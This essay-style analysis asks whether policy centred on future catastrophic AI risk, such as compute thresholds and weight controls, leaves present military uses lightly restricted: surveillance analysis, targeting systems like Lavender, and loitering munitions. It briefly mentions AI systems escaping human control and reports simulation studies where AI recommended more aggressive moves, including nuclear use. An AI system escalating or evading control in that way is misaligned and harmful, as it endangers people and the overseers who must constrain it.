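# Whether framing AI harms around future capabilities weakens restrictions on present military uses

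## The claim and the military uses it concerns

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intercepted communications, suggest targets and steer weapons in the last stretch of flight. Over the same years, much public policy on AI has instead dealt with the possibility that future, more capable models will help someone kill very large numbers of people or will escape human control. Some critics hold that this emphasis leaves the military uses lightly regulated. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make that case about surveillance and targeting in *Mind the Gap*. Others think the two concerns reinforce each other, since a legislator who fears losing control of AI has a reason to care about weapons that choose their own targets. Some defence officials think both concerns have produced too many restrictions. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June 2026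 order on AI in the national security agencies, President Trump complained of the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations.

### Catastrophic risk and its remedies

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the limit of current capability.

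In this debate, catastrophic risk means the risk of mass deaths or comparable damage from such a model. Someone might misuse the model, above all to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Or people might lose control of it, so that it pursues aims nobody gave it and they cannot stop it. The worry about misuse assumes that more computation in training brings new abilities, which may include guiding a novice through work that once took a trained team.

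Policymakers have mostly responded with three remedies, the most direct of which is capability testing. Before release, the developer or an outside evaluator gives the model tasks that would matter to an attacker, such as finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. If the model does too well, the developer adds safeguards.

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to a model once the number of calculations used to train it passes a set limit. Lawmakers like it because a developer can count calculations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, and at $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of models above the threshold had to report to the government. When Khlaaf and colleagues wrote in 2024, almost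 no model had crossed it.

The third remedy is to control model weights, the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, so this remedy means protecting the weights from theft and, in some proposals, limiting their publication.

All of these fasten on the model. A compute threshold works the same way whether the customer is a hospital or an air force.

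### Three groups of present use

Much of the military work at issue is called ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), which means finding and tracking people and things. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that an objection to one military system often fails when applied to another, and say that critics should name the system they mean.

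Surveillance analysis turns raw material into something an analyst can read. According to its marketing, the American company Primer sells software that scans intercepted audio for Russian speech, place names and mentions of weapons, filters out music, translates the rest and summarizes it in bullet points. Such analysis can go wrong in mundane ways, such as flagging a harmless local expression as suspicious.

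Targeting-support systems nominate or rank targets. Titan, a truck that the data company Palantir builds for the US Army, carries hardware and software that support targeting without a connection to the cloud. Better-known systems include Israel's Lavender and Gospel and the Pentagon's Maven.

Both groups consist of decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options for a person who makes the decision. Wood and colleagues point out that systems in both groups can make the same mistake and be equally inaccurate, but that the consequences differ. A wrong name in an intelligence summary may be checked again, while a wrong name on a target list needs only one more approval to lead to a strike, and people tend to trust a machine's recommendation more than they should.

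Semi-autonomous weapons are the third group. The Switchblade 600, made by the American firm AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a small drone that can wait in the air before it dives onto a target and explodes. In earlier versions, an operator flew it, chose the target and gave up control only for the final dive. If the radio link dropped, the guidance system could keep pursuing that target.

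The groups overlap. Palantir's MetaConstellation fuses satellite, radar and social-media data, which makes it surveillance analysis, but it also sends alerts about threats, and an alert can start a strike. The categories "present uses" and "frontier models" also overlap. Lavender is not a foundation model, but the White House has told the security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". A rule about frontier models can therefore miss a military use either because the software is too small or too specialised to count, or because the rule does not restrict what the customer does with it.

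### Semi-autonomous, autonomous, and neither

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts weapons by who picks the target. Its definitions come from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The June 2026 memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, so a later version may define the categories differently.

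In the 2023 version, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A missile that steers itself onto a tank an operator has marked is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, while one that flies to an area and picks out a vehicle there by itself is autonomous. Unlike semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding, with some mainly defensive exceptions.

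The boundary is not always clear. A "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, it is hard to tell whether a person still chose those targets.

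Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends as much on operating procedure as on engineering. The defence company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator still decides whether to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. As armies use them, they are therefore semi-autonomous. If the operator no longer made that decision, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon without gaining any new capability that a test could detect.

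Decision-support systems fall in neither class, because both definitions describe a kind of weapon system. Software that ranks suspects for an officer does not fire a weapon. A crewed aircraft bombs the person at the top of the list, and the aircraft and bomb may both lack autonomy. The directive also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that cue potential targets to an operator or prioritize chosen targets. Oddly, the department's requirements on testing and human judgment apply when that function is built into a drone but, on the usual reading, not when it runs on a server at headquarters.

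Some dispute the usual reading. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's general dictionary, and its test for autonomy concerns what a system does, regardless of what it is built from. On that basis, *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software which selects targets and directs force without a human operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon. That would still leave out software that only makes recommendations. According to Just Security, it is unclear how AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would be classified. Either way, a strike that follows a software recommendation remains subject to the law of war, and software outside the directive avoids only its extra layer of review.

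### What a model can do, and what a customer does with it

AI companies have two kinds of document that are relevant here, and people often confuse them. A frontier safety framework is a company's plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when they appear. A usage policy is a company's rules on what customers may do with its models.

If an intelligence agency uses a moderately capable model to summarise phone intercepts and propose names for a watch list, the framework requires nothing, because the model is no help in designing a biological weapon. The usage policy, or any contract terms that replace it, determines whether the agency may use the model this way. The framework does require safeguards as soon as a company trains a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, even if no customer has misused it or asked to use it.

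A military customer can also negotiate away a usage policy through any-lawful-use terms, which let it use a model for everything the law allows, with no limits added by the supplier. The Pentagon has adopted a policy that requires suppliers to accept such terms. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026 after the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A company that accepted the terms could keep a demanding framework, with its capability tests unchanged, and still have almost no say over military use.

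### Three versions of the claim

"Future risk crowds out present harm" bundles together several claims, and the evidence for one may be useless for another.

The attention claim is that concern about future AI risk reduces concern about present military uses. It assumes that legislators, journalists and funders have limited time, so attention to one subject leaves less for the other. An experiment could support the claim if people who read an article about AI and human extinction then cared less about targeting software, or wanted fewer limits on it, than people who read an unrelated article. Counts of news stories or hearings could also support it if those on military AI fell as those on extinction rose, and nothing else, such as the end of a war, explained the fall. Finding no difference between the groups, or a rise in both subjects together, would count against the claim. A small share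 of coverage for military AI would be weak evidence either way, since the share may have been small before anyone wrote about extinction. An experiment on ordinary readers is also only indirect evidence about a congressional committee.

The scope claim is that rules written for future capabilities are drafted so that present military uses fall outside them. This is the easiest version to check, because a statute's text shows whether it exempts national security or whether its duties begin at a compute threshold that a targeting program never reaches. A frontier AI law that bound a developer in its dealings with a defence ministry would be a counterexample. But a gap in a frontier AI law does not by itself show that restrictions on military uses are weaker. For that, the narrow law has to displace a wider one. Good evidence of displacement would be an early draft that covered military uses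 but lost them when its sponsors turned to catastrophic risk, or legislators who cite the frontier law as a reason to do nothing further.

The cover claim is that work on future risks makes companies and governments look responsible, which lowers the pressure to restrict present uses. Evidence for it would be a company answering questions about its military contracts by pointing to its safety framework, and critics or regulators then letting the matter drop. Both are necessary, because a company may seek cover and fail to get it. Evidence against it would be that the organisations most vocal about catastrophic risk attracted more scrutiny of their military work, or resisted military demands even when doing so harmed them. Anthropic's refusal is an example of such resistance, though one company's conduct cannot show how the reputational effect works across an industry.

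The scope claim can be true even if the attention claim is false. Legislators might care a great deal about targeting software and still pass a frontier AI law that does not cover it, because a different committee handles defence.

### What "weakens" means

Critics claim that the present rules on a given military use of AI are less strict than they would be if the future-risk framing had never taken hold. People who think concern about future risks and concern about present military uses support each other believe the framing has made the rules stricter.

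Critics usually show that $R$ falls short of $R^*$, the rules they think right. This does not prove the claim, because the rules might have been just as loose without the framing, in which case $R_0 - R$ is zero however large $R^* - R$ is. The comparison also has to be separate for each military use, since the framing might loosen the rules on surveillance analysis and tighten those on autonomous weapons.

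Nobody can observe $R_0$, so the evidence has to be indirect, starting with dates. The Defense Department has had a directive confined to autonomy in weapon systems since 2012, more than a decade before the executive order with its compute thresholds, so worry about frontier models cannot be the original reason for the directive's limited scope. At most, it has helped keep the scope limited, if officials or legislators who would otherwise have extended the rules to targeting software were busy with model weights instead. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence such as minutes, drafts, testimony, or a comparison with a country where the future-risk framing never caught on.

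There are also rival explanations, some of them strong. Commanders want speed, governments have long kept their security agencies out of civilian regulation, and wars create demand for whatever works. The White House justified its June 2026 memorandum as a way to stay ahead of adversaries and adopt AI faster, and the public text does not mention catastrophic risk. Official reasons may be incomplete or insincere, but anyone who blames the future-risk framing for such a loosening has to show where the framing influenced the decision.

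## Arguments that one concern weakens or strengthens the other

The complaint that talk of future AI distracts from present AI is older than ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Critics made the complaint more forcefully in May 2023, when hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They called the risk speculative, accused the signatories of hype, and said that such warnings divert attention from present harm and help companies avoid regulation. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists these among the main objections.

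Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark that because money and attention are finite, putting a distant danger first leaves less for people whom AI harms now. He also argued that companies find the distant danger cheaper to address. Fixing biased or polluting systems takes staff and money, whereas he guessed that "mitigating" extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. That guess did not hold up well, since President Biden's executive order, with its reporting duties, followed in October. The premise about finite attention is also weaker than it looks, because a senator's hour on extinction may replace an hour on farm subsidies rather than one on present AI harms. Survey experiments from Zurich also suggest that, for ordinary readers at least, worrying about one AI danger does not reduce worry about another.

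Calo's list of neglected harms included bias, lost jobs, energy use and surveillance, but not targeting. Other writers carried the argument into war.

### Personal data as the neglected route

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that fear of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons led officials to adopt compute thresholds and controls on model weights, neither of which restricts military intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). They regard the assumption that more computation brings new abilities as an unproven hypothesis. Developers have matched large models using far less computation, and an army can have a smaller model built for a single battlefield task that falls well below any threshold. Guarding the weights also helps less than officials hope, because an outsider who can query a model can recover some of its training data or train an imitation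 on its answers. This last point is weaker than they suggest, since some of the work they cite extracted only part of a commercial model, and stealing the weights is still a better way to get the whole model.

They propose regulating data instead. The chips and algorithms behind AI are familiar, they argue, and export rules already cover many of them, so the new risk lies in what a system has learned. Commercial foundation models learn partly from personal information that companies scrape from the web or buy from brokers. The details advertisers use to find customers can also help intelligence services find suspects, so information from people's ordinary online activity can help put them on a target list. Developers cannot easily remove this information from a trained model. Machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing one record's influence from a model, can let an attacker reconstruct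 the record the developer tried to delete.

Khlaaf and colleagues end with five considerations for policymakers:

1. Treat personal information in training data as a national-security risk, perhaps by building on existing data-protection rules.
2. Require traceability for any military AI. Developers would have to document the data, labour and software behind a system, so that a buyer can tell whether somebody has tampered with it.
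3. Find out whether armed forces can build foundation models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and keep secrets better.
4. Limit the flow of citizens' sensitive data to adversaries, and extend the limits to models trained on that data.
5. Protect human rights when governments use these models, for example by restricting the purposes for which agencies may collect and share personal data. Otherwise an agency could buy from a broker what it would need a warrant to collect.

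The premise about training data is the weakest part of the argument. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, the Israeli systems they use as a precedent, are not foundation models. Where's Daddy tells officers when a target arrives at a given place, usually the family home. According to Current Affairs' *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, Lavender learned from examples of Gazans with known links to militant groups, and Israel's monitoring of the territory draws on phone locations, video footage and tapped lines. The precedent shows that personal data can get people killed, but that data came from a state's own surveillance, not a commercial training set.

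Their other examples have the same problem. Primer advertises software that writes targeting reports from open-source material that it takes in at the time of use. In another case, someone used a face-recognition service to find web pages about a stranger, then had a language model work out the person's name and job from those pages. In both, the personal data reached the model as input, and a model trained on no personal data could probably do the same work if it could read well. Khlaaf and colleagues also fear that an adversary could draw insights about a population directly from what a commercial model has learned. That would support their premise, but they cite no documented case.

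"Mind the Gap" argues that the focus on CBRN weapons "occluded" a needed conversation about ISTAR, but leaves open whether officials excluded ISTAR on purpose or simply did not think of it. In February 2024, four months after its order setting compute thresholds for AI models, the Biden administration issued another restricting the transfer of Americans' bulk personal data to "countries of concern", partly because those countries could use the data to refine AI for espionage and military operations. The order does not cover models trained on such data, which supports the claim that the rules are too narrow. But an administration preoccupied with CBRN weapons still acted on personal data, which counts against the claim that this focus drew attention away from other military uses.

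Most of the five considerations would protect Americans from foreign armies. Only the traceability mandate and the human-rights protections would do much to restrain US forces. The traceability mandate could restrain them a good deal, since Khlaaf and colleagues argue that today's commercial models cannot meet it.

### How safe is safe enough

After discussing what the rules leave out, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, examine how military buyers decide that a system is safe. Their model is the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr separated risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. He thought that engineers should estimate the risks but that, in a democracy, they should not choose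 the threshold. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people per year, roughly the risk of everyday living. Other engineers turn limits of this kind into targets for equipment. At the strictest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act, and at the loosest, as often as once in ten.

Nobody has set such a number for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have introduced their own thresholds instead, and have used a supposed race with China and speculative existential risks to justify moving fast. The companies have also changed the meaning of engineering terms. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have applied the term to claims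 such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a failure rate or a setting. An official who sees the familiar term may then approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

The evidence that capability evaluations give cover to military uses of AI is mixed. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence, relied on capability evaluations instead of the usual safety engineering, and its work ended in a new unit for rapid experiments. This fits the claim. However, Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify an official who approved a system because a company's safety language was reassuring, or a military standard that anybody repealed. In their account, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, which defines acceptable risk, still exists, but the new programmes bypass it.

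Their examples from Gaza are hard to blame on a race with China or a fear of extinction, because a war was under way and commanders wanted targets. Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models do poorly in Arabic. An algorithm estimated how many civilians an attack might affect by counting phones nearby, which missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died.

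The paper also combines two framings that can conflict, since people who fear catastrophe disagree about racing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of catastrophic risks and also co-written an article on how the United States can keep its lead in AI. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper discussed below, treats the race itself as a source of catastrophic risk. If the race with China is what lowers military thresholds, some of the people most worried about the future are arguing against the cause of the problem. Khlaaf tends to put supporters and opponents of the race on the same side. She also criticised companies' own limits on military use during the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

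### Which future hides the present

Lucy Suchman, a retired anthropologist and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says in Reason's *AI Warfare Is Boring but Deadly* that the Terminator image "obscures" the data-driven warfare, policing and border control that already exist. Suchman regards AI as a "stereotyping machine" on top of older surveillance networks, and thinks the speed of automated targeting leaves officers less and less room for judgment, even if they review every recommendation.

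Suchman blames the image of the killer robot, which campaigners against autonomous weapons use as much as people who fear superintelligence do. Suchman's own committee wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The objection therefore applies in part to a concern about present weapons. That concern may itself draw attention away from software that ranks suspects for a human pilot to bomb.

In other writings, an optimistic vision of the future is what obscures the present. Suchman's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of a future society that keep money flowing to a technology. In this case, the imagined future is a war where the right software finds the important signals in the noise. Armed forces do not publish enough for outsiders to check their systems, so Suchman turns to policing, where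 an investigation by The Markup found that fewer than 1% of a system's predictions matched reported crimes. The comparison is suggestive at best, since predicting a burglary and recognising a tank are different tasks.

Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, likewise places military AI governance in a gap between "speculative aspirations" that AI will protect civilians and end wars quickly and the realities of present conflict. Schwarz traces these aspirations largely to money. Venture capitalists have put some $130 billion into military technology start-ups since 2021, and they want quick contracts, so they lobby and hire former officials. Drone systems may also need updates every six to twelve weeks, which leaves little time to test each version. Regulators can see where the red lines should be only after a system is in use.

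If Schwarz is right, optimism loosens the rules, and fear of catastrophe has little to do with it. The essay is good evidence that talk about the future can hide present practice, but not that the catastrophic-risk framing in particular is to blame.

Critics have a stronger case against the anonymous "bad actors" in AI safety scenarios. The Current Affairs essay, written by an AI researcher, observes that these actors get a bioweapon recipe from a chatbot but are never the US Department of Defense, which spends more than anyone else on AI weapons. The essay's explanations are that much AI research depends on military money and that Silicon Valley's leaders believe only the United States will use great power benevolently. Both are plausible, and it is easy to check whom companies count as misusers by reading their published policies.

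The essay overreaches elsewhere, though. Its claim that large language models have little current military value is hard to reconcile with the Israeli use that Khlaaf and Myers West describe. It also claims that the field makes "essentially no mention" of war, but some of the best-known writing on catastrophic risk discusses war at length. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, makes the argument more carefully. The paper says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to extreme positions on superintelligence, which it argues undermine effective governance.

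### Complements, or at least not rivals

The simplest reply to the distraction argument is that the two concerns draw on different resources. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, compared their funding to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". It also argued that people who care about social justice will tend to work on algorithmic bias, and people who care about the far future on superintelligence. The institute's own work illustrates its argument, since it released both *Slaughterbots*, a film about small killer drones, and the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

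The argument that the two concerns draw on separate resources is weak when the resource is legislative time, because a congressional committee has one calendar and nobody can donate more hours to it. The argument also shows only that the concerns do little harm to each other, since separate resources would also prevent one concern from supporting the other.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) claim that people concerned with present AI harms and people concerned with future ones have reasons to support each other's work. Policies and partnerships built around today's AI may shape how societies handle more powerful systems, so anyone who fears those systems should care about the rules being written now. People who work on present harms can use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study future ones. The first reason is more useful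 when applied to war, because a government that has never made its army explain a strike recommended by software will find it hard to start when the software is much better.

Another group of writers think that the division itself is badly drawn. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things:

- how advanced the AI is
- how far into the future its effects reach
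- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they could be

Autonomous weapons are a standard near-term example because the technology is close at hand, but their effects on how states fight could be extreme and last for decades. CBRN misuse is treated as a future harm, but officials worried about it because they expected the relevant models soon, and it differs from Lavender mostly in how certain the harm is. On this analysis, much of the disagreement about "the future" is about how much evidence of a danger governments need before they act.

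Confusing the dimensions leads people to answer arguments that nobody made. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom by citing a survey of experts who did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument for worrying about superhuman AI never depended on its arriving soon.

Stix and Maas (2021) worry in *Bridging the Gap* that a community which treats attention as zero-sum will damage its own standing, because policymakers may come to see its members as interest groups rather than experts. Public fights could "poison the well" for everyone. They draw on three historical cases. A bitter public debate in 2003 reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA and won public trust. A network of scientists who opposed missile defence agreed on concrete goals, stayed in contact with Soviet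 colleagues and helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" comes from constitutional law. It describes people settling on a rule while still disagreeing about the reasons for it, as with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Somebody who fears nuclear escalation and somebody who fears for civilians in Gaza could back the same limit on targeting software without resolving their disagreement. Three hand-picked cases cannot show that unity caused the successes, but the missile-defence case is encouraging because it concerned a military system that governments wanted.

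Sætra and Danaher would have both sides use ordinary corporate risk management. Each danger goes on a grid of likelihood against impact, and a manager then decides whether to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it or end the activity that causes it. A chemicals company can deal with spills this year while planning for the failure of its business model. The analogy is flawed because one set of executives runs the company and controls its budget, whereas no single body decides for Congress, the Pentagon and the AI companies together.

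Sætra and Danaher suggest that the camps might work together on banning military uses of AI, though they doubt that everyone would join. The linguist Emily Bender has written that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres connect the preoccupation with extinction to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Anyone who holds that view would see a joint campaign as lending credibility to the wrong people, even if it succeeded.

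### Military AI as a route to catastrophe

If present military uses could themselves lead to catastrophe, there is no need to choose between the two concerns. Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the most general version of this argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly kills or disempowers everyone. Kasirzadeh describes an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic, political and military systems until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

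Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations have each weakened society. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets fail, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction by arguing that none was as interconnected as ours. The paper's response to the objection that nobody could predict such a chain of events is that regulators should therefore monitor for early warnings. It proposes a network of sector-by-sector monitors that share data, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. It calls a strict split between social and existential risks "epistemically unsound".

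Surveillance plays a large part in Kasirzadeh's account, but war appears mainly at the end, as a consequence. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. A regulator who accepted the whole argument would have good reason to monitor military surveillance but no way to tell how much is too much.

A narrower argument links autonomous weapons to the risk of war between nuclear powers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a government that can attack without risking its own soldiers will face less domestic scrutiny. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, agree that replacing soldiers makes it politically easier to start a war. More wars mean more chances that two nuclear powers end up fighting.

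*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two ways in which AI could unsettle the nuclear balance, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after being hit. Swarms of autonomous weapons could destroy command posts, or the nuclear weapons themselves, before anyone responds. AI-based intelligence could also reveal where an opponent keeps its warheads, missiles and submarines, which would make a preventive strike less dangerous for the attacker. Every nuclear state would then have to assume that its arsenal is less secure. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how a nuclear first strike could lead to nuclear winter, famine and possibly extinction.

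Speed makes each step worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares opposing autonomous systems to trading programs that set off a market crash, except that people would die before anyone could intervene. It also cites studies in which AI systems recommended more aggressive moves than human strategists did, in some cases including nuclear use. Those were simulations, and an officer in a real crisis need not follow the advice. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist at George Mason University, told *Reason* that he is especially worried about drone swarms, in which one error could spread through dozens or hundreds of weapons.

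Each link is plausible, but none of these works convincingly quantifies the whole chain. The argument also covers some military uses much better than others. It applies to ISTAR, since finding submarines is surveillance analysis, but only where the opponent has nuclear weapons. It doesn't show how Lavender, which ranks people in a territory with no nuclear forces, could lead to a nuclear exchange. A government could accept the entire argument, keep AI away from nuclear command, and restrict swarms without changing how it targets insurgents.

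Simmons-Edler and colleagues also offer some support for the other side, writing that autonomous weapons have had "comparatively little attention of late" next to superintelligence, though the danger from them requires fewer assumptions about future technology. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for donors, likewise finds the risks of AI-enabled warfare under-studied and under-funded. Both observations are compatible with the claim that concern about future AI draws attention away from present military uses, but neither shows that this happened.

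In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) say they believe fear would help to get restrictions passed. Fear of nuclear war built support for arms control, they write, and pressure from scientists, health organisations and governments led to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. They follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people can agree more easily on evils to avoid than on goods to pursue. They want people to fear weapons that escape human control, and they set aside the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity as fantasy.

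The biological weapons precedent may not apply to autonomous weapons. In slides on their paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the weapons states ban tend to be both inhumane and ineffective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently either. Because too many autonomous weapons already exist, and they are too useful for a ban to win enough support, the researchers favour limits on use, development and autonomy. Nuclear arms control is the closer model. Fear led to caps and inspections but did not eliminate the weapons.

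### The view that both concerns go too far

People who want fewer restrictions seldom discuss extinction and targeting together. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories, and not by "hand-wringing about safety". He was talking about economic competition, but Khlaaf and Myers West quote him to show how the meaning of "safety" has changed. They argue that AI companies had separated the word from reliability, so Vance could mock safety while asking for reliable power plants, even though safety engineering exists to provide that reliability. President Trump's complaint about "undue bureaucracy" in his 2026 memorandum is closer to the military question, but he does not say which concern led to the bureaucracy.

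Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril argued in an April 2025 TED talk that China could launch a surprise invasion of Taiwan unless the United States fields a vast arsenal of AI-driven weapons. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, told CNBC, "Either we will win, or China will win." The Current Affairs essay opposes both men but concedes that Luckey's case is convincing on its face. It replies that AI also makes armies fragile, because an army that depends on data, computing power and skilled staff can lose everything at once if it loses any of them. It argues that when both sides are in that position, striking first looks more attractive.

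Luckey's argument also depends on the premise that present rules stop the arsenal from being built. The Pentagon's directive requires a review but does not impose a ban. The drawback of that rule is therefore delay, and anyone who wants to justify removing it would have to say how long the delay is and what the review catches.

Kyle Bogosian, who writes as a soldier, disputes the argument that autonomous weapons will make war more frequent by sparing soldiers' lives. By the same logic, he says, governments should ban body armour and medics. The comparison has force against the view that risk to soldiers should restrain politicians from going to war. It has less force against the nuclear argument, because autonomous weapons might help to find submarines and body armour does not. A reply posted under *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an essay that treats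 such weapons as practice for governing more advanced AI, puts the burden of proof on those who want limits. It argues that a moral dilemma in designing a weapon is no reason to abandon it unless armed forces are likely to resolve the dilemma badly.

Not all defence officials think this way. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. Kallenborn thinks commanders want careful control over how much violence they inflict, because violence is meant to serve a political goal. Reason also reports an analysis suggesting that Russia had switched off the AI features of its Lancet-2 drones. Armies evidently restrict AI for their own reasons, and neither framing is responsible for those limits.

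### Predictions that would separate the camps

The camps disagree most clearly about what should happen when governments lose interest in frontier risk. If that interest had been crowding out concern about military uses, hearings, funding and proposed limits on those uses should increase. If the two concerns support each other, they should decline together. Vance's side would also expect a joint decline, and would welcome it. President Trump's revocation of the Biden order and his 2026 memorandum look like a joint decline. But an administration that dislikes regulation in general would have taken both steps whether or not the concerns support each other, so a better test would be a country where interest in frontier risk faded without a change of government.

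A focus on future harms may also restrict some military uses more than others. Writers who argue from nuclear risk should expect the earliest limits to fall on AI in nuclear command and on drone swarms, with little change for software that watches or targets people in weaker states. Kasirzadeh's account gives governments a reason to limit domestic surveillance too. Khlaaf and colleagues expect rules based on catastrophic risk to miss all intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) uses.

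Researchers could test Khlaaf and colleagues' claim about personal data by training two similar models, one with personal information and one without, and comparing how well each identifies people from the same intercepted messages. If the claim is right, the gap should be large. If personal data matters mainly as input, the gap will be small, and purging training sets would do little to limit surveillance. Khlaaf and Myers West also predict that weak military testing will spread to policing, energy and border control, which would take longer to test. A civilian regulator adopting the military's looser tests would support the prediction, and the evidence would be stronger if the regulator cited those tests as its reason.

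If Stix and Maas are right, groups that fear extinction and groups that oppose present targeting practices should be able to sponsor the same military rule and get further together than either would alone. Bender's view implies that the extinction groups will not join such a coalition, or will give up the military provisions in exchange for provisions on frontier models. Luckey's prediction is the hardest to test, because the invasion that an arsenal is supposed to prevent might not have happened even without the arsenal.

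## What laws on frontier AI cover and leave out

Judging by their wording, the main AI laws mostly leave military use unrestricted. They either expressly exclude it or place duties on a model's developer, not its customers. It is harder to tell whether concern about frontier models caused this, and the dates of the clauses are better evidence on that question than their content.

### The European exclusion

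The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) quotes Article 2(3) of the draft, under which the act "shall not apply to AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The draft regulated AI by use, banning a few practices and setting requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for frontier models.

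Member governments soon wanted a wider exclusion. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text of 29 November, added national security because the EU treaties leave it to each member state alone. The drafters justified excluding military systems by saying that defence policy is subject to public international law, which they considered the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

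The same document contains a new article on general-purpose AI, the category the EU later used to regulate frontier models. Under that article, selling or using a general-purpose system would not have triggered any of the act's requirements. The officials who widened the military exclusion were therefore also proposing to leave the forerunners of frontier models unregulated, so fear of those models cannot be why they excluded armies.

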